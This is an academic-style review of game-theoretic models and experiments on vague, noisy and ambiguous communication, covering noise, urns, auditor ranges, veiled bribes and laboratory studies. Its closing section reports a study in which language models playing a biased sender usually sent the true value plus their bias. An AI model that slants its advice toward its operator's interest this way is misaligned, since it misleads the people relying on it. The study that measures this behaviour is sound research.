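Survey designers have used deliberate noise since the statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965. In one version, a respondent secretly rolls a die. If it shows 1 to 4, she answers whether she has an embarrassing trait, and if it shows 5 or 6, she answers whether she lacks it. If everyone is honest, two thirds of people with the trait and one third of people without it will answer "yes". A "yes" therefore reveals little about any one respondent, but the researcher can still estimate how common the trait is. The respondent could easily cheat, because nobody else sees the die, so the method works only if she has some preference for telling the truth, which the senders in cheap-talk models lack.

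Even when noise helps both parties, they may disagree about which kind is best. Juliet does best with a channel that imitates her half-honest equilibrium, which gives her a payoff of 0.75 and Romeo 2.25. De Jaegher and van Rooij point out that if she could choose the channel while he watched, she would choose one as close as possible to that equilibrium. Romeo would prefer a channel that loses two thirds of her declarations of love, which gives him 2.50 and her 0.33.

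### Is misreading the same as vagueness?

Blume and Board support their picture of language with evidence that people understand the same words differently. Rohit Parikh asked thirteen people how many squares on a colour chart were red and how many were blue, and no two gave the same numbers. Ehud Reiter and Somayajulu Sripada found that some people took "knowing Java" to mean being able to write complex programs in the language, while others thought it was enough to have heard that Java was popular. A speaker who uses such words can't be sure how her listener will understand them.

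But these differences are more stable than the noise in the model. Someone who counts few squares as red today will probably do so tomorrow, whereas Blume and Board's receiver draws a new interpretation every time. This makes no difference to a sender who addresses a stranger once, since she doesn't know what kind of listener she has. But an adviser who briefs the same person every week can learn how he reads "fair chance" and choose her words accordingly. The model therefore suits announcements to strangers better than advice between people who know each other well.

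Blume and Board compare a receiver who is still undecided after interpreting a message to someone facing a borderline case. But the receiver in their two-state game is unsure only about the state, and learning it would leave him nothing to decide, whereas measuring a man doesn't always settle whether he is tall. The example of a pigeon that goes missing also doesn't involve an open threshold, which is what makes a word vague for Égré and Spector. Blume and Board say they don't want to be drawn into the debate about the word "vagueness", which is reasonable, since their theorems don't depend on it. But a result about noise applies to "tall" or "probably" only to the extent that people misread these words in the way the model assumes.

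Lipman accepts that noise gives vagueness a "very intriguing role" when preferences differ, but he objects that this doesn't explain why people with common interests also use vague language. The noisy models contain no answer to this objection.

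## Which other strategic reasons make vague messages worthwhile?

The pigeon's owner stops using the pigeon as soon as she gets a telephone. In other models, the sender has a reliable channel and enough words to be precise, but she still benefits from being vague because the receiver may dislike unknown odds, exploit an exact answer or turn out to be hostile.

### A listener who fears the worst

With a bias of 0.12, a precise language allows two words, "low" and "high", with the boundary at 0.26. Kellner and Le Quement show that the sender can improve on this with their urn of unknown composition. For example, she can move the boundary up to 0.34, then split the lower interval at 0.29 and the upper one at 0.79. The colour of the ball she draws determines which part of the lower interval she calls "low A" and which "low B", and she uses "high A" and "high B" in the same way for the upper interval.

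A receiver who hears "low A" can't put odds on the two parts of the interval, so he judges each action by the worst average loss it could bring. If he chose 0.17, the middle of the interval, he would lose 0.008 on average in the long lower part and 0.021 in the short upper part. He therefore raises his action to reduce the larger loss. He stops at 0.21, where his average loss is 0.011 in either part and so no longer depends on the urn. "Low B" leads him to the same action, and both "high" messages lead him to 0.71 instead of 0.67. In general, his action for an interval from x to z, split at c, is (x + c + z)/3.

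The receiver's caution makes him act as if the bias were 0.08 instead of 0.12. In state 0.34 the sender wants 0.46, which is midway between 0.21 and 0.71, so she is indifferent between those two actions and 0.34 is the new boundary. It divides the range more evenly than 0.26 did, so her messages carry more information.

| Bias of 0.12 | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
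| Precise language, boundary at 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Urn, boundary at 0.34 | 0.0288 | 0.0336 |

The receiver chooses actions that are 0.04 too high, which lowers his payoff by 0.04², or 0.0016, but the better boundary raises it by 0.0080. Kellner and Le Quement prove that whenever a precise language allows two or more intervals, a small enough shift benefits both parties. The receiver's loss from the shift is the square of its size, while his gain from the better boundary is roughly proportional to it.

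The gains can be larger when the bias is smaller. At a bias of 0.04, the sender can divide the range into four equal quarters and lead the receiver to choose the action she likes best for each. The receiver's loss falls from 0.0132 to 0.0068, and the sender's from 0.0148 to 0.0052. The urn also helps at some biases where a precise language allows only babbling. For example, it can lower the receiver's loss from 0.083 to about 0.069 at a bias of 0.26. *Ambiguous Cheap Talk* (2022), which models the receiver's caution differently, also finds that communication improves when caution moves his action upwards.

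A sender can also use the urn to manipulate the receiver without telling him anything about the state. Suppose she has only two messages, which mean "below 0.8" and "above 0.8" or the reverse, depending on the ball drawn. His caution then leads him to choose 0.6 instead of 0.5. With a bias of 0.12, her loss falls from 0.098 to 0.084 while his rises from 0.083 to 0.093. He would be better off not listening, and Kellner and Le Quement point out that this equilibrium disappears if he can refuse to.

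The sender can still benefit if people know something about the urn's contents. If everyone knew that between a quarter and three quarters of the balls were red, she could still shift both of the receiver's actions by 0.036 in the example with the boundary. A more serious weakness is that the receiver responds to "low A" and "low B" in the same way, so the sender has no particular reason to follow the ball, and the receiver has to believe that she does. Kellner and Le Quement mention "Fedspeak", the cryptic language of Federal Reserve chairmen, as an example of ambiguous language, but it is hard to say what corresponds to the urn in a chairman's testimony. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) reports a laboratory test of whether real listeners become cautious in this way.

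*Modes of ambiguous communication* studies a case where nobody knows the odds of the two states, but the sender randomises with odds that everyone knows. Kellner and Le Quement give the example of medical advice when nobody is sure how common a disease is in different ethnic groups. A doctor with an inconclusive test result would like to hedge between two treatments, which she can do by choosing her recommendation at random. If she has only two messages, a patient who shares her preferences exactly may be harder to guide than one who differs from her a little, because he may hedge again after she has already hedged. A little ambiguity about the odds of the states can make communication possible where there was none, and the sender then gains.

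### A listener who sticks to his plan

The receiver with the urn changes his mind once he hears a message. Beforehand, he would like to commit to choosing 0.17 for both "low" messages and 0.67 for both "high" ones. The colour of the ball only decides which label the sender uses, so he faces no unknown odds if he treats the labels alike. But after hearing "low A", he worries about what it means and chooses 0.21 instead. Kellner and Le Quement cite an experiment in which more people judged each situation separately like this than stuck to a consistent plan.

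If the receiver kept to his plan, using the urn would achieve nothing. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) proves a similar result for a sender who can commit to a way of choosing messages. If both parties judge everything by the worst case and the receiver plans consistently, the sender never gains more from unknown odds than she could from known odds.

The gain from vague messages can return if the sender is less afraid of the worst case. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bank regulator who designs a stress test and an investor who sees the result. The banks are equally likely to be in good or bad health. The regulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

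| | Investment 1 | Investment 2 | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in bad health | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Banks in good health | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

If the test revealed the truth, the investor would speculate after bad news. He will choose investment 1 only if he thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the banks are healthy. The best test with known odds therefore recommends investment 1 whenever the banks are in bad health and a quarter of the time when they are in good health. Otherwise it recommends investment 2. Both parties then get an average payoff of 1.25.

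Suppose one of two tests will produce the result, and neither party knows the odds of each. One test always gives the right recommendation, and the other always recommends investment 1. If the investor follows the recommendations, both parties average 1.5 with the informative test and 0.5 with the useless one. If the odds were known, the informative test could have a probability of at most 75%, because above that the investor would speculate when told to choose investment 1. But an investor who dislikes ambiguity acts as if the useless test were more likely than he thinks it is. For one degree of aversion that Cheng and colleagues work out, both parties can estimate the informative test's probability at 78%, and the investor will still follow the recommendations. The regulator's average rises to 1.28. The investor's also rises, to the equivalent of about 1.27 after allowing for his dislike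 of the ambiguity.

These gains are small and require several conditions. Both parties must prefer the same test. The receiver must have at least three actions available, since Cheng and colleagues prove that the sender never gains if he has only two. The sender also must not know in advance which test will produce the result, because she would then do just as well with known odds. The regulator could create the ambiguity with an urn, but might more plausibly hand the test to outside examiners and leave them some discretion.

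Kellner and Le Quement's sender, by contrast, sees the ball before she speaks, and her method works only on a receiver who departs from his plan. Cheng and colleagues also construct games in which the sender can gain only if the receiver is consistent, and others in which she can gain only if he is inconsistent. Communication never leaves a consistent receiver worse off, but it may harm an inconsistent one. Whether ambiguity helps both sides therefore depends on how the receiver deals with it, which the sender may not know.

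### An auditor who won't name her limit

In the main example of *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025), a firm's manager reports a value for an asset that is hard to sell, and an auditor can reject his figure but can't choose it. Only the auditor knows the right value, X. She loses (r − X)² if she approves a report r and 1 if she rejects it, so she approves any report within 1 of X. The manager gets r if she approves and nothing if she doesn't. He knows only that X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9.

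If she tells him X, he reports X + 1, the highest figure she will approve. Her loss is then always 1, so she does no better than if she had rejected everything. If she says nothing, he reports 8, because every report from 2 to 8 has the same one-in-four chance of approval and he picks the highest. She approves 8 only if X is at least 7, and her average loss is 5/6.

Suppose instead that she tells him X is between 1 and 2.6. A report of 2 is within 1 of every value in this range, so she is certain to approve it. If he reported 2.2, she would reject it whenever X was below 1.2, a one-in-eight chance, and his average payoff would fall to 1.93. He therefore reports 2, which is 1 too high if X is 1, right if X is 2, and 0.6 too low if X is 2.6. He can no longer choose the highest number she would approve, because that number depends on X and he knows only the range.

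If the range has length d and he doesn't want to gamble, he reports 1 more than its lowest value. Her average loss is then

1 − d + d²/3,

which is smallest when d is 1.5. Ranges of 1.5 don't fit exactly into a span of 8. Five ranges of 1.6 give a loss of 0.253 and six of 1.33 give 0.259, so the best division has five, with boundaries at 2.6, 4.2, 5.8 and 7.4. In the table, the manager's payoffs follow from his reports.

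| What the auditor tells the manager | Her average loss | His average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| The exact value | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Whether it is in 1–2, 2–5 or 5–9 | 0.58 | 3.25 |
| Which of five equal ranges it is in | 0.25 | 5.20 |

Both parties prefer the five ranges to silence. But the manager would like the exact value even more, so of the two, only the auditor benefits from ranges compared with full disclosure. Anyone who relies on the accounts may also benefit, since reports are on average 0.2 above the right value instead of 1.

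This auditor uses ranges because the manager would believe a more precise statement, whereas the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game would like to reveal more but can't make the receiver believe her. In Matsuno's model, the auditor has to tell the truth because regulators may punish her if she doesn't. The ranges depend on this rule. If X is 2.7, the truthful range leads the manager to report 3.6, which is 0.9 too high, so she would rather claim the lowest range and have him report 2. In an extension without the rule, Matsuno finds that she can still guide him with vague statements. Like him, she dislikes a report that is far too low, so she has little reason to mislead him by much.

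She might also try a true but unfamiliar range, such as "between 1 and 2.5". The manager then assumes that X is 2.5 and reports 3.5, so she gains nothing. Conlon's objection to the Fed's ranges seems to apply, since a tiny change in wording raises the report from 2 to 3.5. Matsuno shows that a common test for whether an equilibrium is credible supports the auditor's best equilibrium, but the objection still makes it harder to imagine real people behaving this way.

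Matsuno calls an auditor more independent if she is less reluctant to reject reports and so approves a narrower band of them. Such an auditor often gives more exact guidance, as one would expect. But when X may be close to zero, the manager has little to lose by gambling, so the auditor must be especially exact about low values. If X is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6, for example, the lowest range has a length of 1 and the others 1.67. When the auditor becomes more independent, she may narrow the low ranges and widen the high ones so much that she reveals less overall.

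More than 99% of US public companies receive a clean opinion from their auditors, and Matsuno suggests that vague guidance may be part of the reason. The figure is weak evidence for this, because the auditor in the example would also approve every report if she told the manager the exact value. Conversations between auditors and managers are also confidential, so we rarely know what auditors say.

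Vague guidance can also hurt a firm's owners. Matsuno gives an example in which the auditor tolerates errors of up to 20 and the manager first chooses between two transactions. The first is worth between 21 and 63, and the second is worth between 30 and 66, which is 6 more on average. For the first, the auditor's best guidance uses two ranges, and the manager's average report is 51.5. For the second, she uses a single range, and he reports 50. He therefore chooses the worse transaction. If she always told him the exact value, he would overstate it by 20 for either transaction and choose the better one.

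### The veiled bribe

A driver who has run a red light wonders whether to offer the police officer $50. The officer may be corrupt and take it, or honest and arrest her. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) compares an open offer with a hint, such as asking whether there is some way to take care of the ticket here. A corrupt officer accepts the hint. An honest one understands it too but doubts he could prove in court what she meant, so he just writes the ticket.

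Suppose the ticket costs her $200, an arrest would cost her $5,000, and one officer in five is honest.

| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Her average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| She offers $50 openly | $50 | $5,000 | $1,040 |
| She hints | $50 | $200 | $80 |

An open offer is better than silence only if the share of honest officers is below (200 − 50)/(5,000 − 50), or about 3%. The hint is better than silence if any officers are corrupt, and better than an open offer if any are honest.

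This works only because a corrupt officer acts once a remark reaches a certain level of directness, while an honest officer makes an arrest only at a higher level. If both were equally likely to act on any remark, and that probability rose in proportion to its directness, either silence or the open offer would always be best. A hint that each officer acted on half the time would then cost her $620 on average, exactly midway between the average costs of those two extremes.

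Pinker and colleagues explain that an honest officer hesitates to arrest a driver who hints at a bribe because innocent drivers make such remarks too, and arresting one could lead to a charge of false arrest. The driver therefore needs a phrase that innocent people also use, because a phrase that only bribers used would be as risky as an open offer. A corrupt officer may hesitate to accept the bribe, since the driver could be part of a sting operation. If he hesitated more than the honest officer, hinting would no longer be worthwhile. Pinker and colleagues assume how the officers respond rather than deriving it from their incentives, so their model shows when a hint is worthwhile but not how often real officers meet those conditions.

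People also hint when they risk no legal penalty, for instance to get a table at a full restaurant. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, extend the theory to such cases, where the penalty is embarrassment. If a diner hints at a bribe by saying "I was hoping you might have a cancellation", a head waiter who takes bribes can find her a table, and one who doesn't can let her wait without an awkward scene. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* calls this explanation the loophole theory, because a vague speaker can deny what she meant if challenged. But *Communication and deniability* notes that some denials are much more credible than others.

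A hint can be useful even when the listener understands it. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings, she will have little doubt that he is making a sexual proposition. Pinker and colleagues think the hint still helps because it leaves doubt about what each knows the other knows. If Sally turns Harry down, she may think he hasn't noticed that she understood, and they can go on as friends. An open proposal would leave no such doubt.

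A hint that suits both the speaker and the listener can harm everyone else. When the driver bribes a corrupt officer, she saves $150 and he gains $50, but whoever would have received the fine loses $200, and other road users lose the protection of a law against running red lights. The hint doesn't suit an honest officer, who wants to enforce the law but can't arrest her for bribery because she only hinted at it.

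### Who gains, and from what kind of language?

| | Sender | Receiver | What the message leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with unknown odds | Gains | Gains if the shift is small and she reveals more | Which states the word covers |
| Stress test with unknown odds | Gains | Gains in the example | Which test produced the result |
| Auditor's ranges | Gains | Gains compared with silence, loses compared with the exact value | Where in a known range the value lies |
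| Veiled bribe | Gains | A corrupt officer gains, an honest one loses the chance of an arrest | Whether the remark was an offer at all |

The receiver might respond to any of these messages by asking for an exact answer. In the urn example this wouldn't help, because a biased sender's exact report wouldn't be credible. But the manager would believe the auditor if she gave him the exact value, and an honest officer would know how to respond to an open offer. In those two cases the sender is vague because the receiver would believe an exact message and act on it, so the receiver has good reason to resent the vagueness.

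The auditor's ranges, which Matsuno calls vague, are only imprecise, because they have sharp limits that both parties know. In the urn example, the message "low A" is closer to vague, since the receiver can't tell which states it covers. But it has no borderline cases, and the sender, who has seen the ball, knows exactly what she means. The driver's question is ambiguous in the linguist's sense, because it has an innocent reading and a guilty one. The officer usually knows which one the driver intends.

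Of the three, only the driver needs the looseness of ordinary language, because her defence is that other people say the same thing innocently. The auditor could give her guidance entirely in numbers, and the sender with the urn could use any four sounds as messages.

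## What happens when people in experiments are allowed to be vague?

Unlike the players in most of the models, people in experiments usually give words their ordinary meaning, and many dislike saying something false. They also rarely think through everything a biased adviser might do. Vague messages helped them in some experiments, made little difference in one and did some harm in another. The effect depends largely on what the senders would have said if they had been required to be exact.

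Most of these experiments count a message such as "2, 3 or 4" as vague, although it is only imprecise.

### Where vague messages helped

An experiment at Clemson University in 2011 used a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message to the receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most if he matched the sender's number, but she earned most if he chose two above it. With a bias that large, if both players cared only about money and reasoned perfectly, her messages would carry no information about the number. In one version the sender had to name a single number, true or false. In the other she could also say "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5". The 42 subjects, mostly business students, played both versions and switched partners at random.

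| | Exact numbers only | Ranges also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that gave a range | – | 45% |
| Messages that claimed "5" | 51% | 34% |
| Average gap between the message and the true number | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| Average gap between the message and the receiver's choice | 1.30 | 0.98 |

When senders could use ranges, they stayed closer to the truth, and receivers stayed closer to what senders told them. For a range, closeness is measured from its middle number. Only 15% of messages were true when senders had to be exact, compared with 57% of the ranges.

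These gaps measure how accurate the messages were if taken literally, not how much the receivers learned. A sender who said "2, 3 or 4" every time would have an average gap of 1.2 and convey nothing. Some narrowing of the gap was to be expected, because the middle of a range is never 1 or 5. High exact claims also became more accurate, which is better evidence that the messages became more informative. Many senders with low numbers had switched to ranges, so fewer of the remaining exact claims were extreme lies.

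Part of the explanation is that some people are honest as long as it isn't too expensive. Suppose the number is 1 and the sender expects the receiver to believe her. She wants him to choose 3 and can get him to do so by lying. If she says "1", she earns about 57 cents less than if he chose 3. If she says "1, 2 or 3", which is also true, he will probably choose 2, which costs her only 25 cents. Someone who would pay up to 40 cents to avoid a lie will therefore lie when she has to be exact and tell the truth when she can use a range. About 27% of subjects had moderate scruples of this kind, according to a statistical model fitted to their choices.

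Limited reasoning explains the rest. The simplest sender in the model tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes her. A sender who expects to be believed adds two to her number, a receiver who expects this subtracts two, and so on. If everyone continued this reasoning far enough, all messages would become worthless, but most subjects stopped after one or two steps. Allowing ranges made the game harder to think about, and subjects then took almost one step fewer. In the fitted model, this shorter reasoning accounts for most of the increase in receivers' trust, while the new messages were the largest factor in making senders accurate. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from confusion. More practice might have removed it, but subjects played only four to six rounds of each version.

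People using ordinary language can choose from far more than three ranges. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) asked whether senders in earlier experiments had exaggerated only because they had to send a number. They recruited 74 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh, and let half the groups type whatever they liked. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. The sender wanted the receiver's action to be 80 above the state in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the last 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, these biases are 0.4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, and 0.2, where an equilibrium with two words is also possible.

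Minozzi and Woon found that more information got through when senders could use free text than when they could send only numbers. They had expected text to reduce it, bringing behaviour closer to the theory. The correlation between the state and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. The receiver missed the state by 39.0 on average with text and 43.6 with numbers, compared with about 50 if he had always chosen zero. Most of the benefit went to the senders. With the larger bias, text raised their earnings by an estimated $1.16 a round, while the receivers' estimated gain of $0.14 was too small to distinguish from chance.

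Many senders used the text box to write messages without numbers, which gave them more room to be vague. But they could also appeal to honesty or fairness, and the experiment can't separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of these appeals. Removing the number scale did not make people behave like the players in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium.

Agranov and Schotter, in *Ignorance is bliss*, found a clearer benefit from imprecision, but in a game where the conflict is between two listeners. Each listener separately chooses to go to either the Empire State Building or the less famous AXA building in New York. If they choose different places, they usually earn nothing. If they meet, their earnings depend on a number, x, that an announcer knows. The announcer's payoff is the sum of theirs, so the announcer has no reason to favour either listener.

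In the main treatments a computer made the announcements. The table gives the payoffs of the two listeners and shows how often they met.

| Announcement | Payoffs at Empire State | Payoffs at AXA | Both chose Empire State | Both chose AXA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x is 1" | 5, 8 | 8, 5 | 33% | 11% |
| "x is 2" | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 81% | 1% |
| "x is 3" | 13, 10 | 10, 13 | 41% | 13% |
| "x is 1, 2 or 3" | 9, 9 on average | 9, 9 on average | 69% | 3% |

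The famous building was the obvious place to meet when the payoffs were equal, but when they were unequal, each listener had a reason to prefer a different building, and they often failed to meet. The range hid the inequality, because on average neither building favoured either listener. The listeners met about 60% of the time on average across the three exact announcements, and 72% of the time with the range (80% in the last five rounds). The range only helped when x was 1 or 3, and the exact truth worked at least as well when x was 2.

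Agranov and Schotter also had the computer say "x is low" for 1, 2 or 3 and "x is high" for 4, without telling the listeners where the line was. The listeners learned the true value after each round, so they could work out the line. Agranov and Schotter expected "low" to do worse than the range at first. It did do worse over all rounds, but by the last five the listeners met at the Empire State Building equally often with either. By then "low" had in effect acquired a sharp limit, so the result is little evidence in favour of vagueness itself.

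The benefit was also fragile. When Agranov and Schotter changed the middle value of x from 2 to 1.5, the average payoffs at the Empire State Building became 8.3 and 8.8, and "low" no longer helped. To coordinate, the listeners therefore had to believe that the game was fair on average, and being unsure which game they were playing was not enough.

In other sessions, human subjects played the announcer, and many chose on their own to be imprecise. Of those who could name only single numbers, 40% did so, for example by using the same number for several values of x, compared with 58% of those who could list several numbers. In all, 279 New York University students took part, more than in most of these experiments.

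### Where they made no difference

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied a game in which both players can gain if one hides the truth from the other. A leader and a follower each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. The project's value is low, middle or high with equal probability, and only the leader knows which. The table shows a player's earnings in points.

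| Value | Neither contributes | Both contribute | Only the other player contributes | Only this player contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Middle | 40 | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| High | 40 | 180 | 160 | 60 |

The leader decides first, and the follower sees her choice. Suppose she contributes whenever the value is middle or high. When the follower sees a contribution, he knows that the value is one of these two but not which. If he contributes as well, he loses 10 points when the value is middle and gains 20 when it is high, so he gains on average by copying her. Both then earn 90 when the value is middle.

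If the follower knew that the value was middle, he would let her contribute alone and take 100. She would foresee this and keep her points, leaving each with 40. Hiding the middle value gives each player 50 more points in that state. The follower would be happy with this arrangement before the value is known, although he would prefer the truth once the value turns out to be middle.

The players don't need words for any of this, because the follower can infer enough from the leader's contribution. But if a leader who dislikes lying has to name a value in the middle state, she must either lie or reveal the value she wants to hide. She can avoid both by saying "middle or high" or by sending a blank message. This hides the middle value only if she is just as vague when the value is high.

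Serra-Garcia and colleagues tested this with 96 participants at Tilburg University, most of them students of economics or business. A third of them played without messages, a third with exact messages and a third with vague ones as well. Each played 21 rounds. In the middle state, leaders used these messages:

| | Exact messages only | Vague messages also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact truth | 28% | 28% |
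| An exact lie | 72% | 32% |
| A vague message | – | 40% |

Vague messages replaced lies and left the share of exact truths unchanged. One would expect this if the leaders who told the truth were willing to reveal the middle value anyway, while many of those who lied would have preferred not to lie.

The leaders didn't hide the middle value well. When the value was high, they sent the precise message "high" 78% of the time, so a vague message usually meant it wasn't. Leaders contributed and said "middle or high" only 15 times in the whole experiment. The value was middle in ten of these, high in two and low in three. A follower who understood this would have kept his points, but followers contributed 71% of the time after this message. After a contribution with a blank message, they contributed 79% of the time.

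In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, vague messages had almost no effect on what the players earned. Together they earned 87.5% of the greatest possible total with vague messages, 85.7% with exact messages and 87.3% with none. The researchers conclude that vague messages preserved efficiency only because followers failed to see what the messages revealed.

But the followers seem to have ignored exact messages too. When a leader contributed while openly saying "middle", followers contributed 74% of the time if vague messages were also available, but 33% of the time if only exact messages were. The longer list of messages may have led them to pay less attention to words and more to what the leader did, a possibility Serra-Garcia and colleagues consider.

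The lack of a difference is also fairly weak evidence that none exists. Participants played within groups of eight, which gave only four independent groups for each version of the game, and success varied widely among the groups with vague messages. Players also did well without messages, which left little room for communication to help.

### Where they did harm

A college that comes tenth in a ranking is more likely to call itself a "top 10" college than to say it came tenth. The label is true, but it may lead people to expect a better rank. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) uses this example to introduce an experiment in which the sender cannot lie. The state is a whole number from 0 to 5. The sender wants the receiver to guess as high as possible, while the receiver wants to guess correctly.

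In the flexible version of the game, the sender can give any range that contains the true number, while in the precise version she can give only the exact number. She can stay silent in either version. If everyone reasoned perfectly, the receiver would always learn the number, for the reason Sobel gives about senders who can prove how high the state is. He would take "2 to 5" to mean 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5".

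A naive receiver instead guesses the middle of any range, and 2.5 if the sender is silent. The table shows what Deversi and colleagues' model predicts if 43% of receivers are naive, the share they found in the experiment.

| True number | Message in the flexible version | Naive guess | Message in the precise version | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | 2.5 | Silence | 2.5 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 3 | Silence | 2.5 |
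| 2 | "2 to 5" | 3.5 | "2" | 2 |
| 3 | "3 to 5" | 4 | "3" | 3 |
| 4 | "4 or 5" | 4.5 | "4" | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | "5" | 5 |

A naive receiver's average error is 1.25 in the flexible version and 0.67 in the precise one. A sophisticated receiver makes no errors in the flexible version, but in the precise version he can't tell 0 from 1 when the sender is silent, so his average error is 0.17. Banning ranges therefore helps naive receivers and slightly hurts sophisticated ones. With this mix of receivers, it lowers the average error by about 0.16.

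The 158 subjects in Munich behaved much as the model predicts. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time in the flexible version and 51.5% in the precise one. Senders with a 3 or a 4 most often gave the range from their number up to 5. Receivers' guesses after seeing a range clustered at its bottom and its middle, which fits the division into sophisticated and naive receivers.

The overall harm from ranges was less certain. The average error was only 0.06 lower in the precise version, which could easily be due to chance. It was 0.25 lower for naive receivers, a statistically significant difference, and 0.14 higher for sophisticated receivers, which wasn't significant.

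Deversi and colleagues blame the weak overall result on a few odd choices by senders. Eleven times in the precise version, a sender with a 5 stayed silent, although she could have proved that she had the best possible number. In the 70% of rounds in which the sender behaved as the model predicts, the average error was significantly lower in the precise version, by 0.16, as the model implies. They chose this restriction after seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned test would provide. They defend the restriction by arguing that firms and lawyers make fewer such mistakes than students.

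Receivers guessed better with experience. When senders in the flexible version gave a range or stayed silent, receivers' average guess fell from 32% of the way up the possible numbers in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. That was still too high, but vagueness may do less harm than the overall averages suggest when the audience often sees the same tactic and learns the truth afterwards.

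Senders in both Clemson and Munich used ranges to make their numbers look higher, but the ranges replaced different statements. Without a range, a Clemson sender with a 1 would often have claimed "3" or more, so saying "1, 2 or 3" brought her closer to the truth. A Munich sender with a 3 who couldn't use a range had to say "3" or nothing, and she usually said "3", so saying "3 to 5" took her further from the truth. A rule against vague statements therefore makes more sense where someone checks the facts and punishes lies, as with many claims in advertising and company reports. Where nobody can check, the rule may lead people to tell exact lies instead.

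Vague messages may make people both more truthful and more misleading, even when they can lie. In *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) asked people online to report a number they had drawn at random from 1 to 10. Higher reports earned more money. In one task, people could report several numbers, and the experimenters picked one at random to determine the payment. Someone who drew a 3 could report "3 or 10", which is true in that it includes the 3, and be paid for 6.5 on average.

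When reports were anonymous, allowing vague ones reduced the number of participants who lied but raised the average number they reported. Participants used vagueness to earn more without lying. Those whom the experimenters could identify were vague more often, but fewer of them used the most obvious trick, which was to list a 10 alongside the true number. They seem to have worried that such a report would look dishonest. The experiment shows why people choose vague messages, but not whether those messages would have misled anyone, because no receiver had to act on them.

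### Hints, urns and noise

Few experiments have given people messages that are vague in a stronger sense. In Lim and Wu's experiment, what counted as "high" changed with a context the listener couldn't always see. *What happens in vagueness* (2025) describes a game about the kind of illicit deal that Pinker and colleagues discuss. A schemer and an accomplice can work together to take money from a third player, the mark. When a fourth player, the cop, was watching, schemers more often sent the accomplice the message "Some things are better left unsaid". This message usually persuaded the accomplice to join in.

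In a second experiment the schemers wrote their own messages, which were also vaguer when the cop was watching but still recruited the accomplice effectively. This supports the idea that people hint when an open proposal is risky and that the intended listener understands. As with the driver's bribe, someone else is worse off, in this case the mark.

Kellner and colleagues tested how people react to the urn in Kellner and Le Quement's model. The 119 subjects guessed a number between 0 and 100. A computer sent one message if the number was below 50 and one of two others if it was higher. A known cutoff divided the upper half of the range into two parts, and the color of a ball drawn from the urn determined which message stood for which part. Some subjects knew that half the balls were red and half blue, while others knew nothing about the proportions.

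Someone who treats the colours as equally likely should guess 75 after either message, wherever the cutoff is. A cautious receiver like the one in the model would shift their guess towards the shorter part of the range, to 80 when the cutoff is 86 and to 70 when it is 64.

Kellner and colleagues looked for this pattern among the roughly one quarter of subjects who disliked unknown odds and had done well on simpler probability problems. The analysis adjusted for people's tendency to drift towards any number they have just seen. When the urn's contents were unknown, raising the cutoff by 10 raised these subjects' guesses by about 1.3, whereas complete caution would have raised them by roughly 3.5 to 4.2. The weaker reaction is compatible with the theory, because in Kellner and Le Quement's model even a small shift can benefit both sides.

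It is less clear that the unknown odds caused the shift. When similar subjects knew the urn was half red and half blue, their guesses rose by about 1.0, which wasn't significantly different from zero but isn't clearly different from 1.3 either. Subjects may have been cautious partly because the problem was complicated. The experiment also didn't test whether a human sender would use the urn to guide her messages, or whether a receiver would believe that she did. Kellner and colleagues leave both questions to future experiments.

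Two experiments by Andreas Blume and co-authors come closer to the models of noise. In one, a mediator who garbled reports gave senders more reason to be honest, as theory predicts. In the other, random garbling made people more willing to reveal something unfavourable, because they could plausibly deny what their message seemed to mean. Warner's survey method relies on the same protection. Neither experiment tests Blume and Board's noisy language, so their prediction that a biased sender will choose messages that are easier to misread still needs a direct test with human subjects.

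## Do language models become vague when their interests differ from the listener's?

Language models often advise people on behalf of a company with interests of its own. A shop's chatbot, for example, may have information that a cheap product would suit a customer when the shop would rather sell him a more expensive one. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender with this kind of bias can credibly report only a range. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in that game to see whether they would report ranges. Unless the prompt mentioned intervals, the models didn't report ranges and usually named a single number, the true value plus their bias.

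### Exact numbers with the bias added

Each prompt gave the model the bias, the payoffs and the state to six decimal places, and asked for one short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 states for each.

The study first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. It later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. It collected 39,569 messages, including those from some extra prompts about intervals. Newer models already exist and may behave differently.

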